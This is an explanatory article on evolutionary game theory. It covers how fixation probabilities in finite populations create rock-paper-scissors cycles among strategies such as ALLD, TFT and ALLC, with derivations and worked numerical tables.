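# Rock-paper-scissors cycles between strategies in evolving populations, and how fixation probabilities create them

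## Populations, payoffs and the rock-paper-scissors pattern

In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, a population repeatedly passes through the same strategies because each one gives way to another. In the children's game, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Biologists have reported similar relations among strains of bacteria and among the mating strategies of a lizard. Theorists also find them in models of cooperation, where cheats can easily invade a population of unconditional helpers.

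Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in the 1970s, studies such patterns. Unlike classical game theory, which deals with a few players who reason about one another, it deals with a population in which each individual follows a strategy, meaning a fixed rule of behaviour, and studies which strategies become more common. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two ways a strategy can spread. Individuals may inherit their strategies, so that strategies with high payoffs spread because their carriers leave more offspring, or they may copy others who are doing better. Neither process requires anyone to analyse the game, and much the same mathematics covers both.

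### Reproduction, imitation and luck

The standard model of inheritance is the Moran process, in which the population has a fixed size N. At each step, the model draws one individual to reproduce, with better odds for those with higher payoffs, and the offspring replaces an individual drawn at random. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes a common version in which an individual's weight in the reproduction draw is exp(β × payoff), where β is the selection strength. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and the population changes by chance alone. At β = 1, one extra unit of payoff makes an individual about 2.7 times as likely to reproduce.

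In imitation models, individuals change strategy by copying others, rather than through birth and death. One individual compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with a probability that rises with how much more the other earns. Under the most common formula, with β = 1, that probability is 50% when the two earn the same, 73% when the other earns one unit more, and 27% when the other earns one unit less. So unless selection is very strong, a worse strategy can spread by chance, and a better new strategy can die out by chance.

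Individuals can copy only strategies already in the population, but occasionally one mutates and takes up a strategy drawn at random. In García and Traulsen's main example, with 20 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.001, about 1,000 updates pass between mutations, or 50 per individual.

### The payoff matrix and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff matrix lists what each strategy earns against each opposing strategy, with the player's strategy in the row and the opponent's in the column. An individual's payoff is its average over the opponents it meets, so it changes with the make-up of the population. A strategy can therefore do well when it is rare and badly when it is common.

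The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) writes each player's payoff as R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The dilemma requires T > R > P > S. García and Traulsen use T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, a player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

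Matters change when the same two players meet round after round, because a player can now respond to what the other did before. Three strategies recur throughout the literature. ALLC always cooperates. ALLD always defects. Tit-for-tat, or TFT, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With García and Traulsen's payoffs and a 90% chance of another round after each one, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and the average payoffs per round are these:

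| | against ALLC | against ALLD | against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ALLD | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| TFT | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

The 1.3 arises because ALLD exploits TFT once, for a payoff of 4, and earns 1 in every later round.

Comparing the strategies in pairs does not by itself give a rock-paper-scissors pattern. ALLD earns more than ALLC in any mixture of the two. ALLC and TFT earn the same when only those two are present, so only chance changes their relative numbers. Whether ALLD or TFT earns more depends on how common each is. A lone TFT player among defectors earns 0.9 while they earn 1, but once TFT makes up more than about one in eighteen of a large population, its players gain enough from meeting one another to earn more than defectors. TFT also never outscores its opponent in a single match, so it seems an unlikely strategy to beat another in such a cycle.

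### Three outcomes in an infinite population

The textbook rock-paper-scissors game has a simpler matrix. A tie pays nothing, a win pays 1 and a loss costs s:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −s | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −s |
| Scissors | −s | 1 | 0 |

To see what a population playing this game does, theorists usually begin with one so large that luck averages out. The replicator equation then describes its course:

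dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, πᵢ is that strategy's average payoff in the current population, and π̄ is the average payoff of everyone. A strategy that earns more than the average grows, and one that earns less shrinks, in both cases in proportion to its share. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, derive the equation from the assumption that a strategy's growth rate per head equals its payoff minus the population average.

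A population needs at least three strategies to cycle. With two, its state is a point on a line, and a point that moves along a line by a fixed rule cannot cycle. With three, its state is a point in a triangle. Each corner is a homogeneous population, in which everyone uses the same strategy. The edges are mixtures of two strategies, and the centre is the equal mixture of all three. Paper grows when rock is common, scissors grow when paper is common, and rock grows when scissors are common, so the point circles the centre. It may spiral inwards, spiral outwards or follow a closed path.

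A short calculation settles which. Write x, y and z for the shares of rock, paper and scissors and follow the product xyz, which is largest at the centre and zero on every edge. The replicator equation gives its proportional growth rate as

(1 − s) × ½[(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²].

The squared terms are never negative, and they are all zero only at the centre, so the sign of 1 − s determines whether the product grows or shrinks. If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts (s < 1), the product grows and the population spirals in to the equal mixture. If the two are equal (s = 1), the product stays constant and the population follows a closed orbit forever. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds (s > 1), the product shrinks and the population spirals out towards the edges.

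The same division holds when the three wins and the three losses all differ in size. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the general result, which they credit to the mathematician Christopher Zeeman, in terms of the determinant of the payoff matrix. For a rock-paper-scissors matrix, the determinant is the product of the three winning payoffs minus the product of the three losses, or 1 − s³ in the symmetric case. The paths spiral in if the determinant is positive, form closed orbits if it is zero, and spiral out if it is negative. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's example, wins of 0.55 and losses of 1 give a determinant of about −0.83, and the paths spiral out to the edges.

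Closed orbits occur only when wins and losses balance exactly, and the population's starting point determines which orbit it follows. When the population spirals outward instead, it comes close to being all rock, then all paper, then all scissors, and stays longer near each extreme than near the last. No strategy ever disappears, because in an infinite population a strategy's share can fall to a trillionth and still recover.

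### What a finite population adds

In a real population, a strategy's share cannot keep shrinking without reaching zero. In a population of 100, the smallest share above zero is 1%, or one individual, and one unlucky step can eliminate the strategy.

In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) worked out how this affects the balanced game, whose orbits are closed. In their model, two individuals meet at random, and if their types differ, the loser may turn into the winner's type. Nothing pulls the population back to its previous orbit, so random steps move it from one orbit to another until one type dies out, which ends the cycle. If scissors die out first, nothing is left that beats paper, and paper eliminates rock. The average time to the first extinction is about 0.62 × N, where N is the population size and time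 is measured in units in which each individual reacts once on average. A population of 1,000 therefore loses its first type after about 620 units on average.

When wins outweigh losses, selection pushes the population towards an equal mixture of the strategies, while chance pushes it away. Which effect is stronger depends on population size. For a Moran process in which fitness equals 1 − β + β × payoff, Traulsen and Hauert put the critical size at N = 2 + 42/(β(1 − s)). With β = 0.1 and losses half the size of wins (s = 0.5), this is 842 individuals. On average, smaller populations drift to the edges and larger ones move towards the equal mixture.

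Without mutation, even a large population eventually ends up with one strategy, because from any mixture there is some chance that a run of draws removes a strategy, and a lost strategy cannot return. In games where two strategies can coexist, the average wait grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the mixture is permanent for practical purposes. *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics* (Chacón, González-Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of rock-paper-scissors in which a large population kept cycling, a medium-sized one was reduced to a single type after about 150 generations, and a small one after fewer than 50. In other simulations, some individuals could lie dormant, like seeds in soil, and return later. With a strong enough store of dormant types, no takeover occurred in the first 250 generations.

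A strategy reaches fixation when it takes over the whole population. Its fixation probability is the chance that this happens when a single newcomer uses it in a population that uses another strategy. If payoffs make no difference, this chance is 1/N, since each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the one whose strategy eventually spreads to everyone. Selection favors the newcomer's strategy if its fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

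When mutations are rare, each mutant takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The population then spends nearly all its time with every individual using the same strategy, and its history is a sequence of takeovers. For each pair of strategies, we can compare the chances of takeover in each direction and draw an arrow from X to Y if Y tends to replace X. These arrows can form a loop instead of leading to a final winner.

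The prisoner's dilemma can produce such a cycle. Baek and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, calculated fixation probabilities for a population of 100 whose members sometimes make mistakes. A single TFT player takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a newcomer with no advantage. It loses nothing on average against a defector and does better against another TFT player. ALLC can then invade TFT, because one accidental defection makes two TFT players retaliate against each other, while unconditional cooperators keep cooperating. Defectors then take over ALLC, completing the cycle. Mistakes create the step from TFT to ALLC that is missing from the payoff table above. A small cost for playing TFT has the same effect, as García and Traulsen point out.

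This also explains how TFT can replace ALLD without winning a single match against it. Each arrow shows the outcome of a takeover, which depends on what the newcomers earn from one another as well as what they earn against the residents.

### Two things called a cycle

Researchers use "cycle" for two kinds of motion. In one, the strategies' shares oscillate while all of them remain present, as in the closed orbits of the balanced game. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied an infinite population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players in which TFT carries a cost. For some mutation rates and costs, the three shares rise and fall periodically, and the population returns to this orbit after a disturbance. The mutation is essential, because the plain replicator equation has no such orbit for any game with three strategies. Wang,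 Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, found that random payoff shocks that hit the whole population at once can also produce a stable orbit in a rock-paper-scissors game whose losses slightly exceed its wins.

The other kind of cycle is a succession of complete or nearly complete takeovers. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) describes a finite population that moves from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC and back to ALLD, even though ALLD is the only one of the three that is a strict best reply to itself. Fixation probabilities bear on this second kind of cycle, which is the kind that loops of arrows produce.

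The two kinds of cycle can look alike on a graph, especially when an oscillation passes close to the corners, but their timing differs. Payoffs and mutation rates determine an oscillation's period, whereas each takeover in a succession has to wait for the right newcomer to appear and be lucky enough to spread through the population. At a fixation probability of 0.013, about 76 lone TFT players fail to take over a population of defectors for every one that succeeds.

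## Mathematical analysis: how fixation probabilities give arrows

The 0.013 chance that one TFT player takes over a population of defectors comes from a general formula that requires only the payoffs, the population size and the selection strength. The formula is simple because, with two strategies, only the number of individuals using the newcomer's strategy has to be tracked, whereas three strategies require tracking two numbers. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, found no general formula for three strategies in earlier work and developed an approximation. When mutation is rare, the two-strategy formula is enough, because each newcomer faces a single resident strategy and each arrow involves only two strategies.

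### One step of the Moran process

Call the newcomer's strategy A and the residents' strategy B, with these payoffs:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | b |
| B | c | d |

Suppose that j of the N individuals use A. Nobody plays against themselves, so each A player meets j − 1 other A players and N − j B players. Each B player meets j A players and N − j − 1 other B players. The average payoffs are

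π_A = [a(j − 1) + b(N − j)] / (N − 1)

π_B = [cj + d(N − j − 1)] / (N − 1)

and D_j = π_A − π_B is the newcomer strategy's payoff advantage when it has j copies.

In each step of the Moran process, the parent is an A player with probability

j exp(βπ_A) / [j exp(βπ_A) + (N − j) exp(βπ_B)],

which is the A players' share of the population's total fitness. The offspring replaces a B player with probability (N − j)/N. Multiplying the two gives T⁺, the chance that the number of A players rises by one. For the number to fall by one, a B player must reproduce and an A player must die, and the chance of that is T⁻. In all other cases the offspring replaces someone of its own type and nothing changes.

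The counts j and N − j and the total fitness appear in both T⁺ and T⁻, so they cancel in the ratio:

T⁻/T⁺ = exp(−βD_j)

Payoffs therefore affect the direction of the process only through the difference D_j. If A players earn one unit more than B players and β = 0.1, a step down is about 0.9 times as likely as a step up.

The model uses exponential fitness for convenience. In the older version, fitness is 1 − β + β × payoff, which can become negative if payoffs are negative. Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, note that this limits how large β can be, whereas exponential fitness is always positive and allows any selection strength.

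### From single steps to a takeover

Let φ_j be the probability that A eventually takes over when it has j copies. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. For any j in between, the probability must equal its own average value one step later:

φ_j = T⁻φ_{j−1} + (1 − T⁻ − T⁺)φ_j + T⁺φ_{j+1}

Traulsen and Hauert solve this by following the increments, the amounts by which the probability rises with each extra copy. Rearranging the equation gives

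φ_{j+1} − φ_j = exp(−βD_j) × (φ_j − φ_{j−1}).

Each increment is the previous one times exp(−βD_j). The first increment, from no copies to one, is φ_1 itself. The increment from k copies to k + 1 is therefore φ_1 exp(−βC_k), where

C_k = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_k

is the running total of the newcomer's payoff advantage from 1 copy to k copies. All N increments together lead from φ_0 = 0 to φ_N = 1, so they add up to 1, and

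φ_1 = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−βC_k)), with k running from 1 to N − 1.

This is the fixation probability. A negative running total makes its term in the sum greater than 1, which lowers the newcomer's chance, while a positive one makes the term less than 1, which raises it. A disadvantage at the start lowers this chance more than an equal one near the end, because it is included in every later running total.

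If β = 0, or if the two strategies always earn the same payoff, every term equals 1 and the formula gives the neutral benchmark of 1/N.

The sum also simplifies when the advantage is the same at every stage. With D as the constant advantage, the running total is kD and

φ_1 = [1 − exp(−βD)] / [1 − exp(−βDN)].

One round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 is such a case. In a population of 20, a defector always earns 22/19, or about 1.16, more than a cooperator. The difference is slightly above 1 because a defector faces one fewer defector than a cooperator does. With β = 0.1, one defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.121, and one cooperator takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.013. Compared with the benchmark of 0.05, selection more than doubles the defector's chance and cuts the cooperator's to about a quarter.

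### Imitation gives the same formula

Imitation models usually set the probability that one individual copies another to 1/[1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)], where the difference is the other's payoff minus the copier's. The number of A players can change only if the model draws one player of each type, and the A player is equally likely to be drawn in either role. The ratio of the probability of a step down to that of a step up is again exp(−βD_j). The fixation probabilities are therefore identical to those of the Moran process with exponential fitness, although the two processes take different amounts of time.

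Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived a closed-form approximation of the sum for this process that holds at any selection strength. It agreed closely with simulations of a population of 20, run 10,000 times for each starting number of cooperators. The model is still standard, and *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), for example, uses it.

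Values of β can be compared between papers only if the papers define payoffs and reproduction in the same way. Traulsen and colleagues sum an individual's payoffs over all its opponents instead of averaging them, which multiplies the effect of β by N − 1. In Altrock and Traulsen's process, low payoffs also make death more likely, so the ratio becomes exp(−2βD_j), as if β had doubled.

### A worked pair: TFT against ALLD

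This example uses the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs, with matches of ten rounds, and subtracts 2 per match from TFT's payoff. The subtraction could represent the effort of remembering the other player's moves. Payoffs are now totals for a match, ten times the earlier averages per round before the subtraction, so a = 30 − 2 = 28, b = 9 − 2 = 7, c = 13 and d = 10.

In a population of ten, a lone TFT player earns 7. Each defector meets eight other defectors and the one TFT player, which gives (8 × 10 + 13)/9, or about 10.3. The newcomer therefore starts with a disadvantage of 3.3, which shrinks as TFT players begin to meet one another:

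| TFT players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT's advantage, D | −3.3 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Running total, C | −3.3 | −4.7 | −4.0 | −1.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 18.7 | 29.3 | 42.0 |

With β = 0.01, the nine exponentials rise from 1.034 for one TFT player to a maximum of 1.048 for two, then fall to 0.657 for nine. They add up to 8.24, so the fixation probability is 1/(1 + 8.24), or about 0.108, slightly above the benchmark of 0.1.

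The same table gives the probability that ALLD takes over TFT. A single defector among nine TFT players takes over if TFT dies out after starting from nine copies. This happens with probability 1 − φ_9, the last of the ten increments, which equals φ_1 exp(−βC_9) = 0.108 × 0.657, or about 0.071. So a lone TFT player is about one and a half times as likely to take over ALLD as a lone defector is to take over TFT, even though the lone TFT player earns less than the defectors around it.

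### The ratio of the two chances

The step from 0.108 to 0.071 works for any pair. Write ρ_A for the chance that a single A player takes over a population of B, and ρ_B for the reverse. Then

ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(βC_{N−1}).

The last running total contains every payoff advantage from 1 copy to N − 1. The advantage D_j rises or falls in a straight line as j increases, so its average over these values of j is its value at the midpoint, j = N/2. Multiplying that by N − 1 gives

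ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(β[N(a + b − c − d)/2 − a + d]).

For the pair in the worked example, the bracketed term is 10 × 12/2 − 28 + 10 = 42, as in the table, and the ratio is exp(0.42), or 1.52.

The sum over k has dropped out, and β affects only the size of the ratio, not which strategy it favours. In a large population, the term with N outweighs the rest, so the favoured strategy depends on whether a + b exceeds c + d. Game theorists call A risk-dominant when a + b > c + d. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to play A or B expects (a + b)/2 from A and (c + d)/2 from B, so the risk-dominant strategy has the higher expected payoff.

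In small populations the term −a + d can reverse the result. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) gives the example a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1. A is risk-dominant, since a + b = 13 exceeds c + d = 12, but B has the higher fixation probability in populations of up to 17. The two probabilities are equal at 18, and A's is higher from 19 upwards.

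Antal and colleagues also show that if only A and B exist and mutation is equally likely in both directions, the strategy with the higher takeover chance is more common in the long run. This holds at any mutation rate, even when mutants arrive so often that the population's changes can't be described as a series of single takeovers.

### Four kinds of pair

In a large population, pairs of strategies fall into four kinds, depending on whether each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare and when it is common.

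- **Dominance.** One strategy earns more whatever the mixture (a > c and b > d, or both reversed). ALLD dominates ALLC.
- **Bistability.** Each strategy earns more when it is common (a > c and d > b). TFT and ALLD are such a pair in the worked example.
- **Coexistence.** Each strategy earns more when it is rare (c > a and b > d), so selection pushes the population towards a mixture.
- **Neutrality.** The two earn the same in every mixture (a = c and b = d). ALLC and TFT are neutral when TFT costs nothing and nobody makes mistakes.

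Bistable and coexisting pairs have a balance point, the share of A at which both strategies earn the same:

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

Selection pushes the population away from x* in a bistable pair and towards it in a coexisting pair. For TFT and ALLD, the cost of 2 raises x* from 1/18 to 1/6.

These categories are less clear-cut in small populations because nobody plays against themselves. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004) consider a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1. Here A dominates B, yet selection favours B in populations of up to 21. A lone A player earns 1.02, but each B player earns 3 from the A player and 1 from each of its other N − 2 opponents, an average of 1 + 2/(N − 1). The lone A player earns more than the B players only when N is at least 102.

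Neutral pairs show the same effect. With a = c = 3 and b = d = 1, A players meet one fewer A player than B players do, so they earn slightly less. Taylor and colleagues, who set fitness equal to payoff, find fixation probabilities of 1/(2N) for A and 3/(2N) for B at every population size. Both probabilities are exactly 1/N only when all four payoffs are equal, as with ALLC and TFT.

### The one-third rule

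Determining whether a newcomer's fixation probability exceeds 1/N is usually harder than determining which of two strategies is more likely to take over, because the whole sum matters. It is simpler under weak selection, where β is so small that payoffs barely affect the odds. Each term exp(−βC_k) is then close to 1 − βC_k, so the fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the running totals C_1 to C_{N−1} add up to more than zero.

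D_1 appears in all N − 1 of these running totals, D_2 in all but one, and D_{N−1} only in the last, so D_j, the advantage at j copies, has weight N − j. The weighted average of j is (N + 1)/3. Since D_j is linear in j, its weighted average equals its value at j = (N + 1)/3. Under weak selection, then, a newcomer has a better than neutral chance of fixation if its strategy would earn more than the residents' when about a third of the population used it.

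For a bistable pair in a large population, this means x* < 1/3, the one-third rule, which Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, derived first. For populations of any size, their condition is

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, selection favours TFT replacing ALLD if a match lasts more than 10.5 rounds on average in a population of three, more than 6.75 in a population of four, and more than 3 in a large one.

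The rule depends on how weak selection is compared with population size. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* describes the required order of limits, with weak selection taken first and large population size second. If β is fixed and N grows, a newcomer that earns less than the residents while rare eventually has almost no chance of fixation, however small x* is.

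### Two rules for drawing an arrow

Researchers turn fixation probabilities into arrows in two ways. Under the chance rule, an arrow leads from X to Y if a single Y takes over a population of X with probability above 1/N. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* uses this test. Under the reverse rule, an arrow leads from X to Y if Y is more likely to take over X than X is to take over Y. Chen and Fu (2023) draw their strategy network this way in *Identifying Bridges and Catalysts for Persistent Cooperation Using Network-Based Approach*.

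The rules cannot point in opposite directions when the chance rule gives a single arrow. If A's chance is above 1/N and B's is not, A's is also the larger. They part ways when both chances fall on the same side of 1/N. In terms of payoffs, the reverse rule depends on who earns more when each strategy makes up half the population. Under weak selection, the chance rule depends on who earns more when the newcomer's strategy makes up a third. In a large population, the position of the balance point then settles every case:

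| Balance point (share of A) | Bistable, chance rule | Bistable, reverse rule | Coexisting, chance rule | Coexisting, reverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | to A | to A | to B | to B |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | none | to A | both ways | to B |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | none | to B | both ways | to A |
| Above 2/3 | to B | to B | to A | to A |

A shorter match moves TFT and ALLD into the second row. With three rounds and a cost of 0.5, the payoffs are a = 8.5, b = 1.5, c = 6 and d = 3, and the balance point is 0.375. The bracket in the ratio formula is N/2 − 5.5, so the two takeover chances are equal at N = 11. The reverse rule therefore gives an arrow to TFT from N = 12 upwards. For the chance rule, the condition of Nowak and colleagues becomes 11.5N − 18.5 > 12N − 6, which no population size satisfies. ALLD passes the same test against TFT only in populations of five or fewer, so from N = 12 upwards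 the chance rule gives no arrow in either direction.

Stronger selection does not change this. The denominator is the sum of N terms exp(−βC_k), counting the 1 as the term for C_0 = 0, and the average of these terms is never smaller than exp(−β × the average C). If the running totals C_k have a negative average, the denominator therefore exceeds N for every β above zero, and the fixation probability stays below 1/N. With N = 20 and β = 0.1, TFT takes over ALLD with probability 0.033 and ALLD takes over TFT with probability 0.021, both below 1/N = 0.05.

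A takeover can still happen when the chance rule draws no arrow. In this example, a lone TFT player replaces the defectors about one time in thirty. The reverse rule shows which takeover is more likely, but not that selection hinders both. It also gives every pair an arrow unless the two chances are equal, whereas the chance rule can leave out an arrow that would complete a loop.

Coexisting pairs have the opposite problem. With a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1, the balance point is one half. Taylor and colleagues find that, in populations of 30 to 649, a single mutant of either strategy has a fixation probability above 1/N, so the chance rule gives two arrows. Each strategy invades the other easily, but the resulting mixture can last a very long time. Traulsen and colleagues studied the snowdrift game, where the best response is to do the opposite of the other player. In a population of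 20 with β = 0.05, cooperators eventually took over with a probability of about 15%, whether they started as a quarter or three quarters of the population. At β = 0.1, the probability was about 2%. The balance point was nine cooperators, just below half, and this small asymmetry affected the result far more than the starting number did. The two arrows describe such a pair poorly if new mutants can arrive before either strategy takes over.

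### What can change an arrow

Selection strength can remove an arrow under the chance rule but not under the reverse rule. For the ten-round pair in a population of ten, the formula gives:

| β | TFT takes over ALLD | ALLD takes over TFT | Chance rule | Reverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.108 | 0.071 | to TFT | to TFT |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.0019 | to TFT | to TFT |
| 0.2 | 0.103 | 0.00002 | to TFT | to TFT |
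| 0.3 | 0.077 | 0.0000003 | none | to TFT |

Stronger selection at first raises TFT's chance of fixation, because it magnifies the large advantage TFT has once it is common. Beyond β of about 0.21, TFT's disadvantage while rare matters more, and its chance of fixation falls below 0.1. ALLD's chance is almost zero by then, so the reverse rule gives a very lopsided arrow where the chance rule gives none.

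Population size matters under both rules. A newcomer with a fixed advantage is always less likely to take over as the population grows, but this isn't true in all games. In *More can be better*, Pires and Broom (2022) examined all 24 orderings of four different positive payoffs. For twelve orderings, the chance of a takeover always fell with population size, which they proved for nine and found in systematic tests for three. For the other twelve, it could rise over some range of sizes. In some of these cases, the chance falls to a minimum and then climbs to a positive limit. Pires and Broom suspect that this pattern has been missed because of the usual assumption of weak selection. For TFT among defectors, Nowak and colleagues find that intermediate population sizes are best. In a very small population, a TFT player loses too much by helping one competitor, and in a very large one, selection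 against rare TFT players is too strong.

Nowak and colleagues use the same benchmark to define stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable in a population of size N if a lone newcomer earns less than the residents and takes over with probability below 1/N. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2026) applies these two conditions to populations where individuals interact only with their neighbours on a network. Under the chance rule, no arrow leads away from a strategy that meets both conditions against every rival, although a newcomer can still take over by luck.

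Finally, changing how payoff determines fitness can reverse an arrow. The ratio formula holds at every selection strength only if the process depends on payoff differences alone, as it does with exponential fitness or imitation. When fitness is a linear function of payoff, the formula is reliable only under weak selection. For the coexisting pair above, with payoffs 1.9, 1.1, 2 and 1, exponential fitness gives a bracket of −0.9 for every N, so B always has the higher fixation probability, by about 9% at β = 0.1. Taylor and colleagues set fitness equal to payoff for the same pair and find that, in populations of 650 or more, A's fixation probability is above 1/N and B's is below it, so both rules give an arrow to A.

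## Mathematical analysis: when arrows close into a loop

A loop of three strategies involves nine payoffs, because each strategy earns one against itself and one against each of the other two. The payoffs strategies earn against themselves cancel, so only the other six determine whether a loop is possible.

To see why, write u(X, Y) for what an X player earns against a Y player. The ratio formula for the two takeover chances can then be arranged so that the two kinds of payoff stand apart:

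ln(chance that Y takes over X ÷ chance that X takes over Y) = β{(N/2)[u(Y, X) − u(X, Y)] + (N/2 − 1)[u(Y, Y) − u(X, X)]}

The right-hand side is the exponent of the link from X to Y. When this exponent is positive, the reverse rule draws an arrow from X to Y. The first square bracket is the payoff gap, which is how much more Y earns from X than X earns from Y. The second compares what each strategy earns against itself.

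The exponents around a loop from X to Y to Z and back to X add up to βN/2 times the sum of the three payoff gaps, because the second brackets contribute u(Y, Y) − u(X, X), u(Z, Z) − u(Y, Y) and u(X, X) − u(Z, Z), which sum to zero. In a loop all three exponents are positive, so the sum of the gaps must be positive too. Going round the same strategies in the opposite direction reverses the sign of every gap, so three strategies can form a loop in at most one direction.

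A loop requires a positive gap sum, but this is not sufficient, because each exponent must be positive on its own. One large gap can make the sum positive even when one arrow points the wrong way. Strategies' payoffs against themselves can break a loop by reversing one of its arrows. They can also complete a loop, but only if the gap sum is already positive. Selection strength β does not affect whether a loop forms, because it multiplies every exponent.

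The cancellation also holds in some populations where individuals meet only their neighbours. Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, studied individuals arranged in a ring under weak selection. If a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, a strategy's payoff against itself counts for about three times as much as in a mixed population. These payoffs still cancel around a loop, so the same gap sum determines whether a loop is possible.

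Under the chance rule, the condition applies to loops made of single arrows, because a single arrow points the same way under both rules. Two strategies that coexist can have arrows in both directions, and these arrows can close a chain into a loop even when the gap sum is zero.

### Games that cannot have a loop

If both players always receive the same payoff, every gap is zero and there is no loop. There is also no loop if each strategy has a fixed rating r and the gap between any two strategies is the difference between their ratings. Each exponent is then the difference between the two strategies' values of β[(N/2)r + (N/2 − 1)u(X, X)], where X is the strategy and r is its rating. Every arrow leads from a lower value to a higher one, so no chain of arrows can return to its start.

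Game theorists call these potential games, in which a single function describes every player's incentive to switch strategies. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011), in *Decompositions of two player games*, prove that a symmetric game is a potential game exactly when the gap sum is zero for every set of three strategies, a criterion they credit to Hofbauer and Sigmund. They also show that any symmetric game splits into a potential game and a remainder made of rock-paper-scissors games. With three strategies, the remainder is one rock-paper-scissors game multiplied by a constant. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) reaches the same result by building three-strategy games from nine basic ones, of which only rock-paper-scissors is not a potential game.

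More strategies allow more loops. A game with n strategies has n² payoffs and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent rock-paper-scissors components. A 3-strategy game has 1 component for its 9 payoffs, while a 10-strategy game has 36 for its 100.

In the textbook rock-paper-scissors game, where a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −s, every gap is 1 + s and the gap sum is 3(1 + s), so the loop exists however large or small the loss is. An infinite population spirals outwards if s is above 1 and inwards if it is below 1, but this doesn't affect the arrows. Each arrow compares only two strategies, so the arrows can form a loop even when a large population with all three strategies would settle into an equal mixture.

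### The loop of ALLD, TFT and ALLC

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma has a loop when 2 is deducted from the payoff for playing TFT. The table breaks each exponent into its parts and gives the takeover chances for N = 10 and β = 0.01. For comparison, a neutral mutant's chance is 0.1.

| Link | Payoff gap | Difference in payoff against own kind | Exponent | Chance of takeover | Chance of the reverse | Ratio |
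|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD to TFT | −6 | 18 | β(6N − 18) | 0.108 | 0.071 | 1.52 |
| TFT to ALLC | 2 | 2 | β(2N − 2) | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.20 |
| ALLC to ALLD | 40 | −20 | β(10N + 20) | 0.170 | 0.051 | 3.32 |
| Sum or product | 36 | 0 | 18βN | | | 6.05 |

All three exponents are positive and all three forward chances are above 0.1, so both rules give the loop. The first arrow depends on what the strategies earn against themselves. If those payoffs were all equal, the payoff gap alone would point the arrow to ALLD, and there would be no loop.

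In Hwang and Rey-Bellet's terms, this game is the sum of a potential game and a rock-paper-scissors game with wins and losses of 6. In the rock-paper-scissors part, TFT beats ALLD, ALLD beats ALLC and ALLC beats TFT.

An infinite population does not follow this loop. ALLD is a strict Nash equilibrium, so anyone who abandons it alone earns less. Under the replicator equation, any small group of newcomers among defectors therefore shrinks. All three strategies earn the same in only one mixture, with 11 parts ALLC, 10 parts TFT and 6 parts ALLD, but it is unstable. From almost every other starting mixture, the population ends up all defectors and stays that way.

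The loop exists because the population is finite. In a population of ten, a lone TFT player can reach three copies with a little luck, and selection favours TFT from three copies up.

### Rounds, cost and population size

The same calculation works for any number of rounds m and any cost q per match for playing TFT:

- ALLD to TFT: β[N(m − 2 − q) − 2m + q]
- TFT to ALLC: βq(N − 1)
- ALLC to ALLD: βm(N + 2)

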